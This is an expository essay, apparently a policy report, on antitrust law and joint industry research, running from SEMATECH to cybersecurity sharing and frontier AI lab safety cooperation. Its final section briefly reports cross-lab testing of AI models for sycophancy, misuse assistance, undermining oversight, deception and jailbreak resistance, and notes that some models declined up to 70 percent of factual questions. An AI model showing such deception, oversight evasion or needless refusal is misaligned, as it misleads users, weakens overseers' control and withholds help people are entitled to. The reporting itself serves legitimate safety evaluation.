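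Lower spending may not have hurt customers. Song (2006), in *A Dynamic Analysis of Cooperative Research in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated the demand for chips and then simulated how firms would behave with and without joint research on manufacturing. In the simulation, cooperating firms spent a fifth as much on this research as firms investing separately, and they brought out better products less often. Customers were still more likely to be better off with cooperation, because they sometimes paid higher prices for the same quality when firms did their research separately. The results show that more research spending isn't always better for buyers, though they depend on how well Song's model describes the industry.

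### What members and suppliers gained

Irwin and Klenow used the same method to look for effects on profits, investment and productivity. Their two main predictions were that savings from sharing would raise members' profits immediately and by about the same amount, and that better equipment would encourage members to buy more of it.

| | Members, before and after 1988 | Nonmembers, before and after 1988 | Estimated effect of membership |
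|---|---|---|---|
| Return on sales | 23.7% to 30.6% | 15.6% to 18.6% | 5 to 7 points higher |
| Investment as a share of sales | 17.1% to 15.6% | 10.0% to 7.3% | Higher, but not statistically significant |
| Annual growth in labor productivity | 9.6% to 13.1% | 9.2% to 8.9% | Between −0.4 and 5.8 points, not statistically significant |

The estimated effect on members' return on sales is too large to be explained by savings on research alone. If members saved between 1 and 2 percent of sales on research, their return on sales should have risen by about that much. Something else must have raised it by the other 3 to 6 points, unless SEMATECH helped in ways that the sharing hypothesis doesn't cover. The estimated effect on members' return on assets was smaller, at 2 to 5 points. Productivity varied so much from year to year that the data are consistent with either a large benefit or none.

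The evidence from individual companies and projects is more favorable. Intel paid SEMATECH about $17 million a year and believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, according to a 1992 press report that Irwin and Klenow cite. Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, studied the returns to member companies from a sample of projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993. They concluded that SEMATECH had advanced important technologies that would not have been worth developing outside a collaboration.

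That conclusion seems to conflict with the sharing hypothesis, under which members would have done much of the work anyway. But it relies on the companies' own estimates of what the projects were worth. Flamm and Wang point out that members had never consistently tracked the financial benefits of SEMATECH, which makes their estimates somewhat suspect. When a company declined to guess, the study counted its benefit as zero, so the calculated returns may be too low. Studies like this were rare. Link and Finan, in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, noted a "conspicuous absence" of detailed case studies on what companies gained from research ventures.

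GAO also judged SEMATECH favorably in 1992, concluding that it had shown that a consortium of government and industry "can help improve a U.S. industry's technological position" while spending public money responsibly. GAO based this on its earlier technical reviews and on interviews with suppliers, nonmember chipmakers and 19 engineers who had returned from Austin, 14 of whom called their time there valuable or very valuable. It did not try to estimate what the industry would have achieved without SEMATECH. GAO doubted that success would create many American jobs, since members were building factories abroad, and it was uncertain whether other industries could repeat the experience.

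Share prices provide another kind of evidence. Flamm and Wang describe a 1996 dissertation by John Horrigan, who studied how they moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. Members that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained the most. Companies that mainly sold chips, including Intel and Texas Instruments, gained little. This pattern makes sense if SEMATECH helped make chips cheaper, because competition would lead sellers to pass much of the benefit on to buyers. Some nonmembers' shares also rose, which suggests spillovers.

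Irwin and Klenow could measure only the difference between members and nonmembers, so their method would miss part of SEMATECH's value if nonmembers also benefited. A better etching machine that reached every American chipmaker at once might make the whole industry more productive without changing that difference. This became more likely after 1991, when SEMATECH stopped making nonmembers wait a year for new equipment.

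SEMATECH's effect on toolmakers is no clearer. Flamm and Wang compared suppliers that joined its affiliated association with those that did not. Most of their estimates suggested that membership increased suppliers' research spending, by up to about 1 percent of sales, but the margins of error were again too wide to be sure.

The studies measured different things, so they conflict less than their conclusions suggest. SEMATECH could have improved American equipment, as GAO reported, and earned a good return on selected projects, as Link, Teece and Finan found, even as its members spent less on research overall. None of the studies measured whether the benefits to the country exceeded the federal money.

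### Why American chipmakers recovered

Market share is the most common evidence for SEMATECH's success and probably the weakest. Irwin and Klenow thought that a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and the growing importance of microprocessors might explain most of the recovery in market share.

The United States and Japan signed the trade agreement in September 1986. The US government suspended the cases accusing Japanese firms of selling chips below cost. In return, Japan agreed to monitor its firms' export prices to prevent such sales in the United States and other countries, and to help foreign chipmakers sell more in Japan. In a side letter, Japan acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would have more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years, about double their share at the time. The Reagan administration decided in 1987 that Japan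 was not complying and put 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods. Foreign firms reached the 20 percent mark at the end of 1992.

Under the agreement, the US Commerce Department set minimum prices for Japanese firms based on each firm's costs. MITI also pressed Japanese chipmakers to reduce production, which amounted to a government-backed output restriction. DRAM prices rose sharply in 1988, when demand was also strong. Much of the benefit went to the Japanese firms, since most American companies had already stopped making DRAMs. American computer makers paid more for memory. Texas Instruments and Micron gained from the higher prices, as did American makers of EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off.

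The timing also favors the trade agreement over SEMATECH as an explanation for the early recovery. The American industry's profits began to improve in 1988, when SEMATECH was still getting started in Austin. Research usually takes a year or more to affect productivity. Savings from sharing could have come sooner, but Irwin and Klenow note that these savings would have been much smaller than the rise in profits.

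The dollar lost about half its value against the yen between early 1985 and 1988, which made American chips cheaper relative to Japanese ones. Market shares did not immediately reflect this change, because the stronger yen also increased the dollar value of Japanese firms' domestic sales. Japan's share in the late 1980s may therefore have overstated how competitive its firms were, and some of the later American recovery may have been a delayed effect of the exchange rate.

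South Korean companies, above all Samsung, entered the DRAM market in the 1980s, and by 1993 Samsung was the largest producer. Higher prices under the trade agreement had helped the Korean companies, because the minimum prices applied only to Japanese firms. Korean competition explains why Japan lost ground in memory, but it can't directly explain why American firms gained, since every chip Samsung sold also lowered the American share. It may have helped American firms indirectly by making memory cheaper, which made personal computers more affordable and increased demand for microprocessors.

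Japan's economic slump had a similar effect. Share prices there began to collapse in 1990, and land prices soon followed. The large electronics groups that had kept investing in chips through earlier downturns now had less money to do so. Their home market, which had been the world's largest, also grew more slowly. Chipmakers usually sell best in their own country, so slow growth in Japan and a personal computer boom in the United States would have shifted world market share toward American firms even if their factories had not improved.

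The move to microprocessors probably mattered most. Intel gave up DRAMs in 1985 to concentrate on microprocessors, and by 1992 it was the world's largest chipmaker. It owed much of this to IBM, which had chosen an Intel processor for its personal computer in 1981. Software written for that computer ran only on compatible chips, so customers kept buying them. SEMATECH did not design chips and had nothing to do with that advantage. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm 2009) reports that microprocessors grew from 29 percent of American semiconductor shipments in 1995 to more than 46 percent in 2004, when DRAMs made up about 11 percent.

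A change in what customers buy can by itself shift each country's share of the chip market. Suppose American firms have 20 percent of a $60 billion memory market and 70 percent of a $40 billion microprocessor market. They sell $40 billion of chips, or 40 percent of the total. If the two markets swap sizes and American firms keep the same share of each, they sell $50 billion, or 50 percent, without winning any customers from Japanese competitors.

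SEMATECH has a better claim to have sped up the industry's technology in the late 1990s. It led work on a "roadmap" in which chipmakers and their suppliers set out what the next generations of manufacturing would require, when each part had to be ready and which problems needed more research. New generations had arrived about every three years, and SEMATECH set out to shorten the interval to two. The generation with features 250 nanometers wide arrived a year earlier than the 1994 roadmap had predicted. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by about 40 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and about 62 percent a year from 1995 to 1999.

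Flamm thinks coordination contributed to this, but so did stronger competition around the world. Flamm helped devise the Defense Department's policy of encouraging SEMATECH to admit foreign companies, which is a reason for some caution, though Flamm gives plenty of credit to other causes. The benefits also went to chipmakers everywhere. From 1998 the roadmap was an international project that included the Japanese industry, so it can't have done much to put American firms ahead of Japanese ones.

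Some companies repeatedly called for a return to a slower pace because new factories and research were expensive. According to Flamm, these calls had no effect because no firm could risk slowing down while its rivals might keep going. Flamm credits the 1984 Act with protecting the roadmap, but the Act would not have covered an agreement among chipmakers to slow down, like the one the automakers were accused of making.

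### Separating SEMATECH from everything else

A larger sample of chipmakers would not settle whether SEMATECH worked. SEMATECH began within two years of the trade agreement, the fall of the dollar and Intel's exit from memory. Year effects in a regression remove whatever those events did to all chipmakers equally, but SEMATECH's members were mostly larger than other chipmakers and made a broader range of products, so the same events may have affected them differently. Irwin and Klenow tried to correct for this by using company size to predict membership, but size predicted it too poorly to help.

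It is just as hard to say which feature of SEMATECH mattered. Members got a subsidy, a forum for cooperation and protection under the 1984 Act at nearly the same time. A second consortium with the same members but no federal money would have shown what the subsidy added. The closest comparison is SEMATECH after 1996, when its federal funding ended, but by then the American industry had recovered and foreign companies were joining its projects.

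The effect of the antitrust protection is the hardest to isolate. MCC had started without the Act, and the Pentagon's sponsorship of SEMATECH may have reassured members more than the limit on damages did. A smaller venture without government backing would have depended more on the Act. Hundreds of such ventures filed notices with the Justice Department after 1984, and their records are a better source of evidence on the law's effects.

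## 1985-2022: what registered ventures did, and whether they colluded

Companies registered 913 research ventures under the Act from 1985 to 2003, according to the National Science Board's *Research and Development* (2006). Registrations peaked in 1995 and then mostly fell, to 22 in 2003. Two-thirds of the later ventures whose industry is known came from four branches of manufacturing: electrical equipment, transportation equipment, chemicals (including drugs), and computers and electronics. Universities took part in 15 percent of all the ventures and federal laboratories in 12 percent. Most of the ventures formed by 1994 worked on processes, as SEMATECH did, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D*.

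### Why filings fell

The drop in filings does not mean companies lost interest in joint research. A database compiled from news reports shows 695 new technology alliances worldwide in 2003, more than in any earlier year. Alliances among American companies had been the largest group in most years since 1980. The two series don't cover the same activity, since more than half of the 2003 alliances were in biotechnology. Still, companies have little reason to announce a project in the Federal Register if they don't see much legal risk in it.

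Link, Paton and Siegel (2001), in *An Econometric Analysis of Trends in Research Joint Venture Activity*, tried to explain the drop in filings using monthly data from 1985 to 1998. Companies filed more when the American trade balance in advanced technology was worse, as Congress had hoped. This relationship became much stronger after December 1991, soon after the Commerce Department's new Advanced Technology Program had begun sharing the cost of risky research with companies. American firms' share of world high-technology markets then recovered, from 29.2 percent in 1994 to 37.5 percent in 1998, while the program's budget shrank from $512 million in 1995 to $212 million in 1998. Link and colleagues think the recovery and the budget cut may explain why filings fell.

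That is plausible, but one national series can't rule out other changes in the mid-1990s as the cause. The association with foreign competition has two possible explanations. Companies under pressure may have needed joint research more, or they may have expected the government to enforce antitrust law less strictly, a possibility Link and colleagues raise.

### What the first filings looked like

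The economist John Scott studied the first year and a half of filings to see what problem the ventures were meant to solve. A company that can use a discovery in several businesses captures more of its value, as when a firm that makes both cameras and copiers puts a new lens coating in both. In the mid-1970s, many large American firms spread their research across industries for this reason. Scott (1988), in *Diversification versus co-operation in R&D investment*, compared their research with that of the registered ventures and found that coalitions spanning several industries seemed to be taking the place of diversified firms.

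In *Diversification versus cooperation in R & D*, Scott (1993) argued that the ventures did respond to a market failure, because they let companies benefit from knowledge that would otherwise have spilled over to others. But diversified firms had been dealing with the same problem while still competing with one another, and Scott concluded that the Act may well have reduced investment in innovation. Scott also asked whether the Act had stimulated research in the industries with the worst productivity slumps, as its supporters had predicted, and whether that was the right goal.

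Scott's comparison shows how research was organized in two decades, so it can't establish what companies would have done in the 1980s without the Act. The earliest filings are also a poor guide to the law's effects. The government published 22 notices in February 1985, compared with an average of about five a month over the next several years. Link and colleagues attribute most of those early notices to cooperation that had begun before the Act.

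### From laboratories to factories

In June 1989 seven American companies, including IBM, Intel and Hewlett-Packard, announced US Memories, a joint company to make DRAM memory chips. They hoped to raise about $1 billion, and IBM offered to license its 4-megabit design. Memory chips had been scarce and expensive the year before, and American computer makers disliked depending on Japanese suppliers. The 1984 Act did not cover joint factories, so supporters asked Congress to extend it to them.

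The project collapsed in January 1990, before Congress acted. Memory prices had fallen by then, and Apple, Sun and other computer makers declined to invest. Antitrust risk may have added to their doubts, but a limit on damages would not have made the new company's chips cheaper than the ones they could already buy. SEMATECH's members similarly helped improve GCA's steppers later, then bought from Nikon and Canon.

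Thomas Jorde, a law professor, and David Teece, an economist, were the best-known academic advocates of extending protection beyond research. They argued that engineers learn from early production and go back to change the design, so a law that protects only the research stage interferes with the way companies innovate. They wanted to protect ventures with modest market shares and to let the antitrust agencies approve some larger ones in advance.

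Stockdale (1993), in *Antitrust and International Competitiveness*, replied that the case for joint research does not carry over to production. Companies are discouraged from investing in research because others can benefit from it without paying, whereas a chip factory's customers have to pay for the chips they take. Joint production is also more dangerous, since the partners must decide together how much to make. Stockdale added that courts already judged production ventures under the rule of reason and that companies were increasingly forming them, so a new law might mainly benefit consortia large enough to control a market.

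Stockdale had the stronger argument about spillovers. Jorde and Teece were right that some research needs a working production line, but SEMATECH had built one under the 1984 Act without selling any chips, so companies could do at least some of that research without a commercial factory.

Stockdale considered joint research most useful for basic science and for subjects of little commercial value, such as environmental protection, health and safety. The automakers' joint work on smog was research of this kind, but the government accused the companies of using it to delay pollution controls.

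### The 1993 and 2004 amendments

The House passed a bill on joint production in 1990, but the Senate did not vote on one. In the next Congress the Senate passed a bill and the House adjourned without acting. One House version would have denied protection to any venture that was more than 30 percent foreign-owned. The law that finally passed, in June 1993, has no such cap, but a production venture must meet two conditions to limit its damages:

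- Its main production facilities must be in the United States or its territories.
- Each member, and anyone who controls a member, must be American or come from a country whose antitrust law treats American companies in production ventures as well as its own.

The U.S. Department of Justice's model notice, *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, therefore discloses the nationality of each member and of whoever controls it. These conditions are looser than SEMATECH's original ban on foreign-owned members. A Japanese company could qualify if the venture's factory was in Texas and Japanese law gave American firms equal treatment. If a venture failed the conditions, courts would still judge it under the rule of reason, but it could owe treble damages.

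Under the amended text in *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, partners can run a joint factory and divide its output among themselves. They may not sell the product together, divide up customers or restrict what members make elsewhere. An existing factory qualifies only if the venture uses it for a new product or technology. The five battery makers could now build a plant together, but each would have to sell its own share of the batteries. An agreement to delay sales would still fall outside the Act.

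Congress justified the 1993 amendment by finding that antitrust law "may have been mistakenly perceived to inhibit" useful cooperation, and so came close to conceding that the law itself had not been the obstacle. The amendment did not produce a lasting rise in filings, which peaked two years later. Link and colleagues also tested for sudden shifts in how companies responded to economic conditions, and found one in 1991 but none in 1993.

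In 2004 Congress extended the Act to organizations that develop voluntary technical standards through an open process with balanced representation and a right of appeal. Lawmakers reasoned that these bodies gain nothing from antitrust violations and can rarely afford a long lawsuit. The extension does not cover the companies whose employees sit on the committees, so a manufacturer that used a standard to exclude a rival would face the same antitrust law as before. Standards bodies still use the extension. ASTM International, for example, updated its list of activities in a *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2025).

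### A test based on confessions

A joint laboratory gives competitors an innocent reason to meet, and it can also make a price agreement easier to reach and keep. Companies that share technology may end up with similar costs, which makes it easier to agree on a price. If one member then undercuts that price, its partners can punish it by ending the research. Because price-fixers hide what they do, economists have had to test for collusion indirectly.

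Goeree and Helland's *Do research joint ventures serve a collusive function?* bases its test on a change in how the Justice Department treats cartel members who confess. In 1993 the department made leniency automatic for the first company to come forward if no investigation had begun, and possible if one had. The company's executives escaped prosecution too. In 1994 the department offered leniency to individuals who confessed on their own. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

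Collusion became riskier after this because any member might betray the others, but joint research was worth as much as before. If companies joined ventures only for the research, the new policy should not have affected how often they joined. If some also wanted to collude, they should have joined less often.

Goeree, who later took the name Sovinsky, published the final study, *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, alone in 2022. Sovinsky used data on ventures registered from 1986 to 2001 and the accounts of publicly traded companies to estimate, for each year, how likely a company was to join each venture open to it, allowing for its size, cash, research spending and membership in other ventures. After the policy changed, that probability fell by an average of 41 percent among computer and semiconductor makers, 34 percent in telecommunications and 33 percent in oil refining.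 The estimates varied widely with the definition of the market, from 21 to 90 percent for computers and semiconductors. A 2019 version by Sovinsky and Helland had put the average drop at 30 percent.

Companies were unlikely to join any given venture to begin with. An oil refiner had about a 12 percent chance of joining, so a drop of one-third would leave it at about 8 percent. Computer and chip companies had about a 1 percent chance.

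Several checks support Sovinsky's interpretation. The leniency policy had no significant effect on companies' own research spending or patents, so it probably did not make research itself less attractive. In computer markets, the drop was larger for ventures whose members controlled more of the industry, which had the most to gain from collusion. Sovinsky also repeated the analysis with false dates for the policy change and found almost no negative effects.

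The biggest difficulty is the lack of an unaffected comparison group, because the policy applied to every company at once. Sovinsky acknowledges that the internet stock boom and the reorganization of the telephone industry could account for part of the drop. The trade recovery and budget cuts that Link and colleagues identified could also account for part of it. The temporary closure in 1995 of the Justice Department unit that handled notices also affected the timing of filings, and a federal furlough caused further delays that winter.

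The choice of dates is another weakness. Telecommunications companies seemed to respond to the 1993 change, while computer and oil companies responded only after the second change. Sovinsky suggests that telephone companies reacted sooner because regulators were already watching them. But filings in each industry also dropped at about the date that best fits that industry, so the tests with false dates are less demanding than they look. When Sovinsky pooled companies from all industries, the reported drop was only 1.5 to 4 percent, and with an alternative measure of the ventures' market power, the result was a small increase.

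Even if the leniency policy caused the drop, companies may not have been using the ventures to collude. After 1993, an innocent company had more reason to fear that a partner would report an ambiguous conversation to get leniency, and fines were rising sharply. A cautious lawyer might therefore have advised against joining a lawful venture. Supporters of the 1984 Act had complained about this kind of overreaction.

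### A test based on market shares

Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, looked at what happened to companies' market shares after they joined a venture. If a venture lowers its members' costs, they should gain market share from outsiders. If the members use it to collude, they will sell less to raise the price, and outsiders will pick up some of the lost sales. A falling market share therefore suggests that collusion has outweighed any savings from the research.

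The test comes from a standard model in which firms choose how much to produce. Colluding members cut their output if their new profit margin, measured at the old price and output, is smaller than the sum of their old margins. Suppose two members each sell a chip for $10 that costs $6 to make, so their margins are $4 each and add up to $8. If they collude, they will produce less unless their research brings the cost below $2. Since few research projects save that much, successful collusion should usually reduce the members' market share.

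Duso and colleagues started with 785 ventures registered from 1985 to 1999 and matched about 1,000 of the participating companies to financial records. They counted two companies as direct competitors if both had the same detailed industry code. Because companies often belonged to several ventures, the researchers also measured each company's network, the share of its competitors with which it had at least one venture in common. In 1999 Chevron shared ventures with 9 of its 31 competitors, although no single venture included more than 5 of them.

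The table shows the estimated change in a company's market share over three years. An estimate is usually considered statistically significant if it is about twice its standard error.

| Type of participation | Change in market share (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Any venture | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| Only ventures without direct competitors | +3.4 | 2.0 |
| At least one venture with a direct competitor | −0.2 | 0.6 |
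| Small network of competitors (lowest quarter) | +0.4 | 0.8 |
| Medium network (middle half) | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| Large network (highest quarter) | −2.8 | 1.4 |

Only the result for large networks clearly meets that standard. Companies in these networks had an average market share of 16 percent, so they lost about a sixth of it. Duso and colleagues estimate that membership starts to reduce market share once a company's network includes about 18 percent of its competitors. Of the 678 companies that joined ventures with competitors, 198 were above that level at some point. The final version, *Collusion Through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2014), relies on the same test.

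Companies in ventures can lose market share without colluding, since struggling companies may be more likely to join. Duso and colleagues try to correct for this by predicting membership from companies' earlier patents, size and research spending. The correction works only if those things have no separate effect on later market share, and they found no such effect for patents in industries without ventures. But the correction may not fully account for upheaval in an industry. Electronic computers had one of the largest networks, connecting 16 of 34 companies in 1991, when established computer makers were losing customers to newer sellers of cheap personal computers.

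Spillovers are also a problem for the test, which assumes that the savings from research go mainly to members. Outsiders sometimes benefit just as much. Companies outside SEMATECH, for example, could eventually buy the equipment it had helped to improve. Research shared among direct competitors is especially likely to be useful to other companies in their industry, so members could lose ground without colluding.

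Large groups of competitors may also just be bad at working together. Duso and colleagues reply that large networks of noncompetitors gained market share, so size alone was not the problem. But competitors have more reason than noncompetitors to hold back their best ideas, which fits Branstetter and Sakakibara's results from Japan.

Both studies are therefore suggestive, and neither measures prices. Their agreement makes the findings somewhat more credible because they use different methods, though both draw on the same register. Neither supports the claim that joint research usually leads to collusion, since Duso and colleagues found no average effect even among ventures between competitors. Collusion is a more convincing worry among companies that meet a large part of their industry through several ventures. This complicates Jorde and Teece's earlier argument that a research venture might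 need many competitors as members to overcome spillovers.

The Act's notices are badly suited to detecting this problem. Each one lists the members of a single venture, so the agencies would have to combine many notices to see how often the same competitors meet.

### The memory chip cartel

DRAM makers fixed prices between 1998 and 2002. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty in the United States and paid more than $732 million in fines, according to Sovinsky. Micron, which had also taken part, avoided charges by cooperating under the leniency policy.

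No known evidence links the DRAM cartel to joint research. Sovinsky notes that the companies had belonged to various research ventures, including SEMATECH, but does not show that anyone discussed prices there. Micron announced in 1992, years before the cartel began, that it was leaving SEMATECH. A few companies made most of the world's DRAMs and sold nearly identical products to the same large computer makers, so they had the motive and opportunity to collude without joint research.

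The DRAM cartel is better evidence against the claim, made by supporters of joint production, that foreign competition would keep American partners from colluding. Stockdale disagreed with that claim. Foreign competition doesn't protect customers if the foreign rivals join the agreement, and the cartel included companies from South Korea, Germany, Japan and the United States.

Both studies also cite a 1990 oil case as a reason for suspicion. In that case, an appeals court ruled that lawsuits begun in the 1970s, before the Act, could go to trial. The court did not find anyone guilty, although Duso and colleagues write that six companies were found guilty of sharing price information.

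### What courts have done with the Act

Courts have rarely dealt with the Act. No known reported decision has reduced a plaintiff's award because a venture had filed a notice.

The Open Software Foundation was one of the few registered ventures to face a major private suit. Several computer makers formed it in 1988 to develop a version of the Unix operating system. Addamax, a small maker of security software, accused the foundation and two of its members of forcing down the price of such software. The trial judge found that their conduct had not been a material cause of Addamax's losses, and an appeals court agreed in 1998. It also observed that genuine joint ventures rarely fall under the per se rule. Because Addamax lost, the Act's limit on damages did not affect the outcome.

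The Supreme Court took a similar view of joint ventures in *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006). Shell and Texaco had combined their refining and gasoline sales in the western United States in a company called Equilon, which charged one price for both brands. Gas station owners called this price-fixing. The Court held that a lawful joint venture may set the prices of its own products without violating the per se rule. The station owners had not argued under the rule of reason. The decision relied on ordinary antitrust law, and the Act would not have covered Equilon's sales because it excludes joint marketing.

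Rulings like these make the Act's rule of reason clause less important, since courts now reach the same result without it. The limit on damages still matters in principle, but few lawsuits have been filed, for at least three possible reasons. Registered ventures may have done little harm, or joint research may never have carried much legal risk. Some injured companies may also have decided, as Morron feared in 1985, that actual damages were not worth a long and expensive case.

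## 2014-2026: from cyber threats to joint AI safety testing

Congress relaxed antitrust law for joint research and production to help American companies keep up with foreign competitors. When companies sought similar relief for cybersecurity, and later for AI safety, the main argument was about security: companies that don't warn their rivals about a danger leave one another and the public easier to harm.

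### Sharing warnings about cyberattacks

A bank that finds a malicious file on its network can send the file's digital fingerprint to other banks, whose software can then block the same attack. The fingerprint contains no information about the first bank's prices or plans, and no bank agrees to sell less. This kind of cooperation therefore carries much less antitrust risk than a joint factory or even a joint laboratory.

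The Justice Department accepted that reasoning in 2000, when the nonprofit Electric Power Research Institute asked whether energy companies could exchange information about security practices, weaknesses and eventually live attacks. The department replied in a business review letter that it did not intend to sue, as long as participants did not discuss prices, purchasing or future products. Lawrence (2023) recounts in *Soft on Crime* that the institute had seen its members share more about the Year 2000 computer problem after the department approved similar programs in other fields. This suggests that official reassurance can encourage sharing, though the institute was seeking more reassurance at the time.

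On April 10, 2014, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* applied the same analysis to every industry. The two agencies would use the rule of reason, and they considered the exchange of technical threat information highly unlikely to reduce competition. Bill Baer, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, called the matter an "antitrust no-brainer" in *Assistant Attorney General Bill Baer Speaks at the Pen and Pad Briefing*.

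As in 1983, officials offered little evidence that antitrust law had stopped anyone. They wrote that some companies "may be hesitant" to share because lawyers had warned them about it, but Lawrence points out that they gave no evidence for this. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a 2026 Just Security article supporting AI legislation, changes "may be" to "were" when quoting the sentence and presents it as a finding by the agencies.

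The law firm Venable objected at once in *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) that companies had wanted a safe harbor or protection from liability and had received neither. Lawrence criticizes the agencies for merely repeating existing policy. They copied passages from their 2000 guidelines and the energy institute's letter but left out the kind of worked examples that had made the guidelines useful.

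Congress rejected dozens of cybersecurity bills, several of them because critics feared that companies would pass private messages to the National Security Agency, before it passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. Under the act's antitrust clause, companies do not break antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures, or help one another deal with a threat, for cybersecurity purposes. A separate section denies protection to price-fixing, market division, boycotts and exchanges of customer lists or competitive plans.

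This goes much further than the 1984 Act did for research:

| | 1984 Act, as amended | 2015 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Protected conduct | Joint research, production and some standard-setting | Sharing cyber threat information and related help |
| Type of relief | Safe harbor: rule of reason, with actual damages if the venture files a notice | Exemption |
| Notice to the government | Needed to limit damages | Not needed |
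| Expiry date | None | Yes |

The 2015 Act is weak evidence that agency guidance was not enough, although supporters of AI legislation see it as proof. The Act also limited other kinds of liability and shielded shared information from public-records requests. Companies wanted those protections too, and antitrust agencies could not have provided them. Just Security concedes that the Act may not have changed the boundaries of antitrust law much, but argues that it gave companies a great deal of certainty.

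Recent lapses in CISA 2015 offer a rough test of how much information sharing depends on it. Congress let the Act expire on September 30, 2025, and revived it on November 12, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). It lapsed again on January 30, 2026, and Congress renewed it on February 3. The security chief of the health industry's information-sharing center told Infosecurity Magazine that the first lapse had almost no effect on the rate of sharing (*CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*). Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, gave a similar account in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting.

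Those two observations are consistent, because established groups already had agreements, habits and their lawyers' approval, and they could expect Congress to renew the law soon. A company considering its first exchange with a competitor had none of these. The lapses therefore suggest that existing cooperation can survive without an exemption, but they are weak evidence of whether it would have started without one.

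The Act was still in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on December 11, the date Congress set in a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House version of the annual defense bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul wants any long renewal to include limits on officials' efforts to influence speech on social media, an obstacle that has little to do with antitrust.

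### What frontier labs already do together

The companies that develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier labs, have cooperated on safety without any new law. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum funds outside safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities in their models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that the public knows very little about how this sharing works, which makes it hard to judge how much the members tell one another.

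OpenAI and Anthropic went further that summer by running their own safety tests on models the other had already released. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have blocked the tests. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behavior such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed the right instructions, resisted attempts to bypass their safety training, and avoided false statements and deception.

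Both companies published findings unflattering to one side or the other. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including ones about biological weapons. But it judged OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, at least as well behaved overall as its own models. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the right instructions but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to bypass their safety training. In one test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, which limited their false statements but also made them less useful.

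An outside tester can notice problems that a developer has overlooked or become used to, and as competitors, the two companies had a reason to look hard for flaws in each other's models. The results are less useful for ranking the models, because each lab had built its tests around its own systems, many scenarios were artificial, and the two sets of tests differed.

The timing was a bigger limitation. By the time the companies published their results in late August 2025, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1. Testing before release would let a developer fix a problem before the public is exposed to it, but it would also require the developer to show a competitor its most valuable unreleased product.

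### What holds the labs back

Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may explain why the two companies tested only released models. That is a guess, and trade secrecy explains the choice at least as well. A tester with enough access to an unreleased model could learn what it does best, estimate when it will launch and perhaps use its answers to train a competing model. SEMATECH's members similarly worried about sharing their newest manufacturing processes, even though the 1984 Act protected them.

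The response to distillation provides better evidence of antitrust fear. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all disclosed large distillation campaigns by Chinese companies. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it at all.

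This testimony is more specific than anything Congress heard in 1983, and it is hard to explain by secrecy or rivalry alone. The useful information, such as suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of use, would reveal little about how a lab builds its models, and every lab would gain from catching the same offenders.

The labs' lawyers also have reason to distinguish identifying distillation from countering it. A lab that receives a warning can decide by itself to close a customer's account. If several labs agree to close that customer's accounts, they are jointly refusing to serve it, which can violate antitrust law. The customer may be innocent, or may be a small company whose product competes with theirs.

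Other evidence of antitrust fear comes mostly from people who want the law changed or clarified. Anthropic asked for guidance in a 2024 submission to the Commerce Department. An article in Just Security reports that employees of leading labs often mention their lawyers' antitrust concerns in private. The article comes from people who helped develop a proposal for legislation. Outsiders can't check what the employees said, but such legal advice leaves little public record, as in the 1980s.

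Rivalry matters too. In summer 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI's engineers had broken terms that bar customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. SpaceXAI is not a member of the Forum, although it faces the same antitrust law as the six companies that are.

Joint testing also takes money and staff time. A lab has to adapt its tests to an unfamiliar model, pay for computing and assign scarce researchers to a project that partly benefits a competitor. Larger labs can do this more easily, just as large chipmakers could more easily spare engineers for SEMATECH. Antitrust relief would lower the cost of legal advice but not the money or staff time needed for the testing itself.

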